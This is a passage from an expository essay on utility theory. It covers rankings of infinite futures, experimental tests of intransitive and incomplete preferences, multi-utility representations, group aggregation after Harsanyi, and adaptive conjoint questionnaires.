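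We can prove this with the same intervals as before, even if each generation's life is either bad (0) or good (1). Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be a list of the fractions between 0 and 1. For any number p between 0 and 1, let X(p) be the future in which generation n has a good life exactly when rₙ is less than p. Let Y(p) be the same future, except that the first generation with a bad life in X(p) has a good one. By the Pareto principle, Y(p) is better than X(p), so the values of the two futures are the endpoints of an interval for p.

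Now take a larger number q. Every generation with a good life in X(p) also has one in X(q), and so do infinitely many others, because infinitely many fractions lie between p and q. Y(p) has only one more good life than X(p). If the generation with that extra good life has a bad life in X(q), equal treatment lets us move the good life to a generation that has one in X(q) but not in X(p). X(q) then ranks above Y(p) by the Pareto principle. The interval for q is therefore above the interval for p, so each interval must contain a different fraction, and again there are more intervals than fractions.

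A ranking can exist without a utility function, as the car buyer's does. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete and transitive rankings of endless futures can satisfy both principles, but nobody can state one of these rankings, unlike the buyer's, which takes one sentence. Svensson started with the comparisons that the two principles settle and used the Axiom of Choice to extend them to all the others. According to this axiom, there is a way to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if no rule determines which.

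*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) showed that something like this axiom is unavoidable. Suppose a fair coin flip for each generation decides whether it has a good or a bad life. Because finitely many swaps never affect the ranking, a theorem of probability implies that one random future ranks above another with probability 0 or 1. The probability can't be 1, since the second future is equally likely to rank above the first, and they can't both rank above each other. So it is 0, and two random futures tie with probability 1. Some group of futures, all tied with one another, must then contain a random future with probability 1.

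Reversing the first generation's coin in every future in the group makes each future strictly better or strictly worse, so none of the altered futures belongs to the group. But a reversed fair coin is still fair, so the altered futures also have a total probability of 1. Two groups with no member in common can't both have probability 1, so the original question has no answer. In mathematical terms, the ranking is not measurable.

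In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a version of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. It keeps the other standard axioms but replaces the Axiom of Choice with a weaker one that allows a sequence of choices, each depending on the last. Rankings like Svensson's don't exist in this version, so nobody can prove from its axioms alone that they exist. According to Zame, these axioms are enough for almost all of formal economics. Even with the full Axiom of Choice, nobody can write down a formula that defines a ranking and prove that it satisfies both principles.

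Zame also claimed, wrongly, that any such ranking must leave almost all pairs of futures tied. In a correction to Zame's paper of the same title, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen adapted Svensson's method to obtain a ranking with almost no ties. Zame had added the sizes of two sets in a way that is valid only if they are measurable. His other theorems still hold, because their proofs assume that the sets are measurable and derive a contradiction.

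Lauwers (2010) reached a similar conclusion with a different proof in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*. Take an infinite sequence of dates that divides the future into eras. In one future, life is good in the odd-numbered eras and bad in the others, and in a second future the reverse is true. A complete ranking has to compare the two. Lauwers considered the collection of all sequences for which the ranking places the second future higher, and proved that one can always move a sequence into or out of this collection by deleting some of its dates. A collection with this property is called non-Ramsey, and Solovay's set theory contains none.

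The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared a proof of this kind to being told that a treasure exists but not where it is. Lauwers borrows the comparison and adds that, in this case, it is certain that nobody will ever find out. A vision of the good can therefore exist as a complete ranking even if it is impossible to locate.

Planners who need a usable rule have to give something up. Discounting each generation by 2% relative to the one before produces a utility function, but a good life in generation 100 then counts for about 14% as much as one in generation 1. The "overtaking" rule treats generations equally and prefers one future to another if its running total eventually stays ahead by some margin. Its ranking is incomplete, since it can't compare (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, …), where the first future's lead alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

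### Preferences that go in a circle

No utility function can represent the preferences of someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. It would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which makes u(a) greater than itself. Vectors compared in dictionary order can represent the car buyer's preferences but not these, because dictionary order is transitive too.

Tversky argued in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that people have such cycles in predictable circumstances. He used five gambles, shown here with their prizes in 2007 dollars, as converted for a later experiment.

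| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Suppose someone gives priority to the chance of winning but ignores differences of 2/24 or less. Neighbouring gambles differ too little in their chances to matter to her, so she chooses the bigger prize, picking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But she picks e over a, because its chance of winning is 4/24 higher, and so her preferences form a cycle.

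*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky tested this. He gave 18 students a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose from each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, so Tversky took a student to prefer the gamble they chose more than half the time. By that standard, he found statistically significant cycles in five of the eight students' preferences.

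In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's statistical test and found only one significant case. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected to the standard itself. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 20 cases out of 30, so her preferences are cyclic by Tversky's standard. But she chooses whichever place is nearer to where she has been teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. A utility function can represent her ranking on each day, but the function differs from day to day.

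They therefore asked whether a person's choices could come from any mixture of transitive rankings. If P(x, y) is the proportion of times she chooses x over y, a mixture requires, for every three options,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

The adviser just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. He fails, with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, although he looks more orderly. At least 80% of his rankings would have to put A above B and B above C, so he should choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

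Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of these inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 18 unscreened students. Each made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Of the 54 tests, one for each student on each set, two showed significant violations, both by the same student, and chance alone could produce that many at a 5% threshold.

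In simulations, their test detected 76.6% of randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of transitive rankings could produce. But it can't detect every cycle. A person who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the less preferred option a third of the time, produces the same figures as the adviser.

Later work has given Tversky more support. Ranyard and colleagues report that a 2014 analysis, which compared how well rival models predicted the data, found strong evidence against any mixture of transitive rankings for three of his eight students. Similar analyses of four replications found such evidence for about a quarter of the participants. However, *Risky decision making* cites several failed attempts to reproduce his pattern.

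Choice frequencies alone may not show whether violations of transitivity are genuine, but response times add information, because people tend to decide more slowly when they are close to indifferent. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used both to analyse two datasets. They concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations were genuine, and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could explain them. The evidence now suggests that some people do have cyclic preferences, at least over options designed to produce them, but that many apparent cycles come from changing preferences or mistakes.

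### The guest who won't take the last apple

Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. He takes one if the fruit basket holds two, but politely takes nothing if it holds only one. If we describe the outcomes only as "apple" and "nothing", he seems to prefer an apple on one occasion and nothing on the other, so no single utility function fits both choices.

The obvious remedy is to describe the outcomes more precisely. The guest cares about the difference between "taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else" and "taking the last apple". If "nothing" ranks between them, the utilities (1, 0.5, 0) fit all his choices. A point does represent his preferences, but it lies in the utility space for three outcomes instead of two.

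If the remedy lets us describe outcomes however we like, a utility function can fit any behaviour, so the theory excludes nothing. We can add to each outcome the full list of alternatives that were available. No outcome then appears in more than one choice, so no two choices can conflict, and we can give 1 to whatever the person picked and 0 to whatever she turned down. Even the stamp collector who pays to go round in a circle has a utility function over "stamp A when B was on offer", "stamp A when C was on offer" and so on.

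The word "preference" can also be defined so that the axioms hold. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, considers a definition on which preferring A to B just means expecting more money from A. Such "preferences" are transitive by definition. But people reasonably pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, so preferences in this sense have little to do with what it is rational to choose.

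John Broome's answer is to restrict how we describe outcomes, so that the theory rules out some preferences. We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest passes this test because taking the last apple deprives someone else. The stamp collector fails unless she can explain why it should matter which other stamp was on offer.

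With this restriction, we can no longer use the axioms alone to judge whether someone is irrational, because we first have to decide which differences are worth caring about, and people sometimes disagree about that. One of Tversky's students might say that losing with gamble a is worse if she turned down e, because she would regret having passed up the better chance. Whether her preferences form a cycle, and are therefore irrational, depends on whether regret is a good reason to treat the two losses as different outcomes.

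Broome's test also doesn't settle who has a utility function in the descriptive sense. Suppose another guest takes an apple only when the basket holds an even number, and can give no reason. Broome would not let us distinguish "an apple from an even basket" from "an apple from an odd basket". But an economist needs that distinction to predict what this guest will do, and a utility function that includes it will predict his choices perfectly. The test is a good answer to the charge that rationality has become empty, but someone who only wants to describe behaviour has to restrict the descriptions in some other way, for instance by fixing them before seeing the choices.

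Even a justified new description raises a further difficulty. In Broome's example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone climbing. We can break the cycle by splitting "home" into "home after turning down Rome" and "home after turning down the mountains". A complete ranking must then compare these two outcomes. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between them, because each arises only when he is offered a different alternative to home. We can therefore ask him which he would prefer, but we can't observe him choosing.

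## The undecided chooser, whose preferences fill a region

A graduate has thought for months about whether to go into law or music, and prefers neither. The law firm then adds £3,000 a year to its offer. She would rather have the law job with the raise than without it, but she still doesn't prefer it to music. Her ranking leaves out the comparison between law and music, so it violates completeness, and no single utility function can represent it. This is true even though her preferences don't go in a circle and she gives no value strict priority over another.

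### Why a small raise rules out indifference

She is not indifferent between law and music. If she were, music would be exactly as good to her as law without the raise. She prefers law with the raise to law without it, so by transitivity she would also prefer law with the raise to music, but she doesn't. By contrast, someone who is indifferent between two identical mugs will take whichever one comes with a pound.

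Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa gave a version of it in 1974, and Joseph Raz later discussed a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The chooser has to notice the improvement and care about it, so a raise of a penny would prove very little. People who can't taste one grain of sugar may be indifferent between no sugar and one grain, between one grain and two, and so on, but not between no sugar and a spoonful.

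Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, saw how hard it is to tell indifference from a missing preference. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), he chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete because nobody strictly prefers A to B and B to A at once. But for the graduate, this relation is not transitive. She does not prefer law with the raise to music, or music to law without the raise, yet she does prefer law with the raise to law without it.

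### Two utility functions instead of one

We can describe her with two utility functions:

| | Law | Law with the raise | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-leaning function | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Music-leaning function | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

She ranks one option at least as high as another only if both functions do. Both rank law with the raise above law without it, so she prefers law with the raise. With or without the raise, the law-leaning function ranks law above music and the music-leaning function ranks it below, so she has no preference between law and music.

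The raise is worth 0.05 on both functions, and the gap between law and music is 0.10 on each, or two raises. If the firm offered a raise worth three times as much to her, law would score 0.75 and 0.55, and she would choose it over music. We can therefore measure her indecision in units of the original raise. If we rescale both functions so that law is 0 and law with that raise is 1, music is −2 on the law-leaning function and 2 on the music-leaning one.

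Robert Aumann began the study of such preferences in 1962 by looking for a single utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the person prefers it. The reverse need not hold, so a lottery can have the higher expected utility without being preferred. The average of the graduate's two functions, (0.50, 0.55, 0.50), is one example. As Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, a person who maximises such a function will choose an option that is no worse, by their own preferences, than any other available. But we can't recover the graduate's preferences from the average, because it ranks law and music equally and law with the raise above music, and she holds neither view.

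A whole set of functions does better. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept the other axioms and dropped completeness. They proved that there is then a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U

where E(u, p) is the expected utility of p according to u. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Continuity here means that if one sequence of lotteries converges to p, another converges to q, and she ranks each member of the first at least as high as its partner in the second, then p ≽ q.

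The theorem covers every finite set of outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, extended it to infinite sets whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He also proved that it can fail for larger sets, such as all safety scores between 0 and 1, unless the continuity condition accounts for how close the outcomes are to one another.

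Many different sets can represent the same preferences. Adding the average function to the graduate's two changes none of her comparisons, and neither does doubling every number in one row. According to Leonetti, her preferences do determine a single enlarged set, which we get from any set that represents them by adding every function we can reach by multiplying by positive numbers, adding constants, mixing functions and taking limits. Apart from total indifference, the graduate's enlarged set contains exactly the functions on which music is worth between −2 and 2 raises more than law.

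### The cone of functions and the offers it leaves open

The enlarged set is a cone. After we subtract the mean from each row, the graduate's two functions are rays 131° apart in a plane, and their mixtures fill the slice between them. This slice meets the circle of preferences in an arc. With four outcomes, her region would be a patch on the sphere, or an arc if two functions were still enough to describe her preferences.

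The cone also shows which offers the graduate would welcome. Someone with a single utility function welcomes any offer whose arrow is less than 90° from her ray, but the graduate welcomes an offer only if it raises her utility under both functions. The two half-planes of welcome offers overlap in a wedge of 180° − 131° = 49°, and she turns down offers in the opposite wedge. She has no preference about offers in the remaining 262°. If the direction of an offer is random, she has a preference in about 27% of cases. The exact angles for three outcomes depend partly on convention, but a wider cone of functions always means a narrower cone of welcome offers.

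We can also recover her original slice from the offers she welcomes, because it contains exactly the rays within 90° of every such offer. Her preferences therefore determine the cone. Leonetti's proof uses the same fact in any number of dimensions, namely that a closed convex cone is the dual of its own dual.

Advice based on a single function at the edge of the cone can contradict the graduate's preferences. Suppose she can have law with the raise, or toss a coin between music and law without the raise. The law-leaning function assigns 0.65 to law with the raise and 0.55 to the coin toss, while the music-leaning function assigns 0.45 to both. By Dubra and colleagues' rule, she strictly prefers law with the raise, because it is at least as good on both functions and better on one. But an adviser who used only the music-leaning function could recommend the coin toss.

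Evren proved a theorem for a stricter rule. The chooser prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set rates it strictly higher, and she is indifferent only if every function rates them equally. This requires her strict preferences to survive any small enough change in the probabilities. Under Dubra and colleagues' rule, her preference for law with the raise over the coin toss doesn't survive, because even the slightest extra chance of music makes the coin toss better on the music-leaning function. Under Evren's rule, she has no preference between the two. We can then think of each function as a possible self, whose favourite is always something she might reasonably choose. The drawback, which Evren concedes, is that the chooser may not prefer an option that is better on almost every function and equal on the rest.

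### A coin toss better than either of its outcomes

She could also take a job in the legal department of a record company, which scores 0.54 on the law-leaning function and 0.44 on the music-leaning one. Law without the raise scores 0.60 and 0.40, and music scores 0.50 and 0.50, so she prefers neither of them to the new job. But a coin toss between law and music scores 0.55 and 0.45, which is higher than the new job on both functions. She therefore prefers the coin toss to the new job, even though she prefers neither of its possible outcomes to that job.

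*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) raises an objection based on cases like this. According to the principle of Negative Dominance, a person should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that anyone with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options must violate either this principle or the independence axiom.

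A defender of incomplete preferences can answer that the principle asks for too much. If the graduate decided on law, she would prefer law to the record company, and if she decided on music, she would prefer music to it. So one outcome of the coin toss is better than the record company however she decides, but which one depends on her decision. Someone who still finds the preference absurd could give up independence instead. Evren reports that Manzini and Mariotti's theory, which is based on intervals of utility, rules out this pattern. But in their theory a person can prefer p to q and lose that preference once both are combined with a large enough chance of the same third option.

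### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

The two functions describe which comparisons the graduate makes, but not why she leaves the others open.

She may have a complete ranking without knowing what it is. Perhaps she values music more than law by 0.7 of a raise, and would learn this from a year at a conservatoire. The arc then contains the points she hasn't yet ruled out, as it would for an observer who had asked her too few questions. But on this account it is odd that the raise doesn't settle her choice. If she thinks her two functions are equally likely to be the true one, the averages are 0.50 for law, 0.55 for law with the raise and 0.50 for music, so she should choose law with the raise. She could reply that the two functions have no common scale. Multiplying the music-leaning row by 10 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it puts music first in the average.

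John Broome argued in 1997 that cases like hers are a kind of vagueness. If the law salary rises in small steps from almost nothing to a fortune, music is better at the bottom and law at the top, with a range in between where neither is clearly better. Broome thinks that "better than" has no sharp boundary there, just as "bald" has none. Each function in the arc is then one way to make her values precise, and law is definitely better only if every function ranks it higher. On each function, law is better, music is better or they are equal. Completeness therefore survives in the sense that it is true that one of the three holds, even where it isn't true of any one in particular.

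Broome prefers vagueness because of a principle about borderline cases. Suppose it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music. Broome concludes that law is better, since only law has any claim to be. If he is right, a range of salaries where it is plainly false that either career is better would need an exact upper limit instead of fading out gradually, which is hard to believe. Critics such as Erik Carlson reject the principle. If law might be better than music but might also be merely not comparable with it, the possibility that law is better doesn't seem enough to make it better.

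Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In her example, Mozart is clearly a more creative artist than some terrible painter, who then improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. One small step surely can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. But neither is better, and a slight improvement to one wouldn't make him better, so they aren't equal either. The weak point is the premise about small steps, which resembles the premise that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Wlodek Rabinowicz has connected parity to sets of preferences by proposing that two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Each function in the arc then represents one permissible set of preferences.

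The same arc fits all three accounts, but it contains a point for the graduate to find only if she is ignorant of her own ranking. If her values are vague, more reflection may never narrow the arc to a point. If law and music are on a par, she has already compared them correctly, and Chang thinks she can make one of them right for her by committing to it.

### Testing whether people are undecided or indifferent

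A person who declines to choose may be torn, or may not care. Flanigan and Si (2026) illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Strong priorities conflict if you can save either your mother or a thousand people, but little is at stake under any priority if you can save either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They study how to learn what a person wants an automated decision rule to do. In their simulations, forcing a torn person to choose could lead to large errors about her values, while letting her report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed.

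Genuine indifference is common, so experimenters can't treat every tie as indecision. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 50 menus of consumer goods to 138 people and let them pick more than one item from each menu. Most came close to maximising a utility function with at least one real tie, and typically more than three.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) gave people separate ways to report indifference and indecision. More than 1,300 people compared gambles such as $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. They estimated each person's preferences from her answers, used the estimate to predict her choice in a question she never saw, and paid her according to that prediction. She therefore had a reason to skip a comparison if her answer would be misleading.

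In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know which gamble they preferred. This answer came up in only about 3% of all comparisons, and in about 7% of those made by people who gave it at least once. People took longest over these comparisons, which tended to involve gambles that were far apart. When the gambles were more complex and ambiguous, 76% reported some indecision.

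The participants also made the same comparisons without the option to decline. Their choices then violated transitivity far more often, and the indecision and indifference they had reported earlier accounted for about a third of the violations. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions, and they treat this as indirect evidence of incompleteness. That figure is harder to interpret, because a single slip is enough to include someone in the 95%. However, reversals were most common on the questions where other people most often reported indecision, which random slips would not explain.

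The graduate is unsure what she values, but people can also be undecided because they are unsure what will happen. Someone choosing health insurance may not know how much risk she is willing to take or how likely she is to fall ill. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 43% of people who were unsure of an event's probability reported indecision, but so did 36% of those who were sure. The proportion reporting indecision was about the same when participants were told the exact probability. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the indecision came from tastes.

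In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) object that this method doesn't give people a strict incentive to answer truthfully, and that it can't accommodate someone who would rather randomise between the gambles than have either one. In their experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, they also said what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be equally good, and they could answer with a range. If the lottery's chance fell within that range, they received the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

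Suppose someone gives the range 45% to 55% for both shapes. For a lottery with a 54% chance of winning, she accepts an even mixture of the lottery and a bet on the left shape, and does the same for the right shape. If her preferences are complete, she must rank each mixture at least as high as the lottery. The usual assumption is that blending two such options produces nothing worse than the lottery, so she must also rank an even blend of the two mixtures at least as high as the lottery. But a bet that is half on the left shape and half on the right wins 50% of the time, so the blend wins 52% of the time, and she would be ranking a 52% chance of the prize at least as high as a 54% chance. If her preferences are incomplete, accepting a mixture shows only that she didn't prefer the lottery, so there is no contradiction.

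Halevy and colleagues found that many choices fitted ordinary expected utility, but those that didn't were often incompatible even with a very general class of complete preferences. Since everyone wants to win more money, this experiment measures indecision about beliefs, not values. It is strong evidence that some people have incomplete preferences over bets, but it doesn't show how often people are undecided about careers. Nielsen and Rigotti's work is closer to that question, though it relies more on honest reporting.

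### Losing the raise in two trades

Critics of incomplete preferences argue that a trader can exploit them. Suppose the graduate has an offer of law with the raise. The trader offers to swap it for a place in music, and she may accept because she has no preference between the two. He then offers to swap music for law without the raise, and again she may accept. She now has an option she ranks below the one she started with. The trader can sell the raise back to her for part of its value and start again.

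This argument is weaker than the one against the stamp collector, who preferred each new stamp to the one she had, because the graduate's preferences never require her to swap. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, note that someone whose strict preferences contain no cycle is not vulnerable to a strict money pump. Critics reply that it is bad enough if she can lose the raise without making a mistake at any step.

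Planning ahead helps her somewhat. If she knows that she would accept the second swap, she should refuse the first, because the two together exchange law with the raise for law without it. If she doesn't foresee the second swap, she can still protect herself by following a rule of never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. After she gives up law with the raise for music, the rule excludes law without the raise.

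The objection to the rule is that it makes her choice depend on the past. Another graduate with the same preferences who was never offered a raise may swap music for law. If only the future matters to a rational choice, the two graduates should have the same options. Edward McClennen rejected that assumption in his theory of "resolute choice", in which a person carries out a plan even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes this as cooperation between a person's present and future selves, and asks whether people are psychologically capable of it.

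Remembering one rejected offer seems to require little willpower, especially when the graduate has no preference for breaking the rule. The exploitation argument therefore gives her a good reason to keep track of what she has given up, but little reason to invent a preference between law and music. Indecision can still be hard to see in behaviour, because after the first swap she turns down law without the raise, just as someone who preferred music would.

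### A group with no single ranking

Now suppose the law-leaning function belongs to a mother and the music-leaning one to a father, and they are deciding together whether to pay for their daughter to train in law or in music. They both rank law with the raise above law without it, but they disagree about music. They agree on exactly the comparisons that the graduate makes.

Durand and colleagues proved that, for a group of any size, a utility function respects every ranking of lotteries that all members share if and only if it is a weighted sum of the members' own functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, these functions therefore form the cone spanned by the members' functions. The proof moves back and forth between functions and welcome offers, the same step that determines the graduate's cone.

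Two people with exactly opposite preferences can still share indifferences, so the cone excludes some possible compromises. Suppose one voter cares only about electing candidate 1, and another cares only about keeping candidate 1 out. Both are indifferent between any two lotteries that give candidate 1 the same chance of winning. A compromise that ranks candidate 2 above candidate 3 would break one of these shared ties. Only the two voters' own preferences and total indifference preserve all these ties.

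The parents still have to make a decision, so they may want a complete ranking. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about what it must look like. Hosoya (2023) gives a general version in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*. Suppose that each of n people has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function uᵢ, that the group's ranking has one too, called v, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then

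v = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

for some weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b. So far, some weights could be zero or negative. We can choose weights that are all positive exactly when the group also prefers any lottery that some members prefer and the rest find at least as good. For the parents, every such ranking is a point on the arc between their own two points. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which one.

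### Why equal weights can mean anything

A weight has no meaning until we fix the scale of the utilities it multiplies, so equal weights are not necessarily fair. Even with equal weights, rescaling one person's row can change which option has the highest total, as it did for the two people 44° apart. With the parents' rows as they stand, law with the raise wins with a total of 1.10. If we multiply the father's row by 10, music wins with 5.50. We could undo the change by giving the father a weight of 0.1, but then it is hard to say which pair of weights was the equal one.

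A scale for comparing lotteries does not automatically measure how much an improvement matters to someone. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made this objection in 1957, and Amartya Sen later objected that Harsanyi's approach rules out giving priority to the worst-off. Hosoya makes Luce and Raiffa's point more precise by comparing Harsanyi's theorem with a similar one for functions that measure the strength of improvements directly. If both theorems apply to the same society, and some mild-looking conditions hold, each person's lottery scale must coincide with the function that measures the strength of their improvements. Since the two seem to measure different things, Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's assumptions is much stronger than it looks.

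In an August 2026 paper that measures everyone's utility in a common unit, Caradonna and Raines explain why Harsanyi's weights are indeterminate. In their framework, if a planner uses only utility differences measured in that unit and otherwise accepts versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a fair social ranking, the planner must add up the utilities without further weights. Choosing the unit therefore takes the place of choosing weights. When people choose between lotteries, one possible unit is a fixed shift of probability from some outcomes to others, as long as everyone welcomes the shift.

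The parents both welcome a move from law to law with the raise, which is worth 0.05 to each of them. They also both welcome a move from a lottery with a 60% chance of law and a 40% chance of music to law with the raise for certain. That is worth 0.65 − 0.56 = 0.09 to the mother and 0.45 − 0.44 = 0.01 to the father. Dividing each parent's row by the value of the move, and then adding the rows, gives these totals:

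| What counts as one unit for both parents | Law | Law with the raise | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from law to law with the raise | 20.0 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Moving from the 60–40 lottery to law with the raise | 46.7 | 52.2 | 55.6 |

Law with the raise wins with one unit and music wins with the other, although both parents welcome both moves. With only these two people, a suitable move can produce any pair of positive weights, so requiring a common unit doesn't rule out any point between the ends of the arc.

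The requirement is more restrictive in larger groups. Caradonna and Raines prove that if a sufficiently varied group of people choose by expected utility and agree on the worst prize, the only possible units are of two kinds, or blends of them. The first is a fixed shift of probability, which leads to a weighted sum like Harsanyi's. If the shift is from the worst prize to the best, the result is "relative utilitarianism", which gives everyone's utility the same range. The second kind increases the chances of all prizes except the worst in the same proportion. Adding up utilities in that unit is equivalent to multiplying people's gains over the worst prize, as Nash did for Bill and Jack. The two voters with opposite views of candidate 1 have no common unit, because no shift of probability could please them both.

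## An adaptive questionnaire that searches for one person's point

Even if a person's preferences are settled and form a single point, an observer who has seen only a few of her choices can only place that point within a region, because many utility functions fit those choices. Market researchers narrow the region with conjoint analysis. They show a person several versions of a product, ask which she would choose, and work out from her choices how much each feature matters to her. *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) and *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) describe questionnaires in which each question depends on the person's earlier answers.

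### Two cuts in a triangle

Suppose a woman looking for a flat cares about three attributes, or measurable features: quiet, a short commute and space. Each flat has a score from 0 to 1 on each attribute, and her utility for a flat is

u = q × quiet + c × commute + s × space

The weights q, c and s are never negative and add up to 1. The worst possible flat therefore has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1.

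The possible sets of weights form a triangle. At each corner she cares about only one attribute, and at the centre she cares about all three equally. Each point determines her utility for every flat, so it is a complete set of preferences over flats. Even if every score were 0 or 1, there would be eight kinds of flat, and preferences over eight options normally need a six-dimensional sphere. The triangle has only two dimensions because we have assumed that the values of the attributes add up. If quiet matters to her only in a flat large enough to work in, her preferences are not in the triangle.

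The questionnaire first offers her two small flats, one quiet but far from work, the other noisy but close to it. She picks the quiet one, so q ≥ c. The line q = c runs from the "space" corner to the middle of the opposite side, so her answer removes half of the triangle.

She then compares the same quiet flat with a noisy one that is both spacious and close to work. This time she picks the noisy flat, so q ≤ c + s. Since the weights add up to 1, q is at most 1/2. The points where q is greater than 1/2 form a smaller triangle at the "quiet" corner. Its sides are half as long as those of the original, so it has a quarter of the area, and all of it lies in the half that her first answer left. The share that remains is

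1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4

This quarter is a triangle with corners (q, c, s) at (0, 0, 1), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), so she may care only about space or not care about it at all. If we had to guess her point, we could take the triangle's centre, about (0.33, 0.17, 0.50).

### Choosing the next question

Suppose all the remaining points are equally likely, and a question divides them into shares p and 1 − p. She gives the first answer with probability p, which leaves a share p of the region, and otherwise leaves 1 − p. On average, the share that remains is

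p² + (1 − p)²

On average, an answer leaves 0.5 of the remaining region if the question splits it evenly, and 0.82 if the split is 10% to 90%. Toubia and colleagues therefore look for the questions whose answers are hardest to predict. A choice between two flats is useless if one is better on every attribute, because every point in the triangle predicts the same answer. It is also useless if her earlier answers already settle it.

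Many questions would cut the remaining region in half. One is a choice between a spacious flat that is noisy and far from work and a small flat that is quiet and close to work. This compares s with q + c, so the cut is the line s = 1/2. Another is a choice between a flat that scores 0.5 on quiet and a flat that scores 1 on commute, where both score 0 on everything else, so the cut is the line q = 2c. Either question leaves one eighth of the original triangle.

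The question about space is still better. The region is long and thin, with its two furthest points about 1.22 apart. Cutting across it at s = 1/2 reduces that distance to 0.71, whatever she answers. The cut at q = 2c runs lengthwise, and one of the two answers would leave a thin region as long as the original. Toubia and colleagues prefer cuts across the longest axis because they know least about her in that direction.

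Real products have more than three features, and finding the longest line inside a region with many dimensions could keep the person waiting between questions. The program therefore replaces the region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, of roughly the same shape, because its longest axis is easy to calculate. The ellipsoid's centre is the region's "analytic centre", the point with the largest geometric mean of distances to the region's sides. For the flat hunter, this is again the point (0.33, 0.17, 0.50), which lies on the line s = 1/2.

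The questionnaire published in 2004 offers four products at a time. The program finds the region's two longest axes and the four points where they meet its edge. For each point, it designs the product that a person with the weights at that point would choose on a fixed budget. It sets the price of each feature so that someone at the centre of the region would find all four products about equally good. Choosing one product amounts to comparing it with each of the other three, and these comparisons together leave about a quarter of the region.

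### Wrong answers

The 2003 questionnaire asked people how much more they liked one product than another. Each answer gives an equation. If the flat hunter says quiet is worth exactly 0.1 more than a short commute, only the points on the line q = c + 0.1 remain. People's numbers are never perfectly consistent, so after enough questions no point fits all the answers, and the program has to switch to another method.

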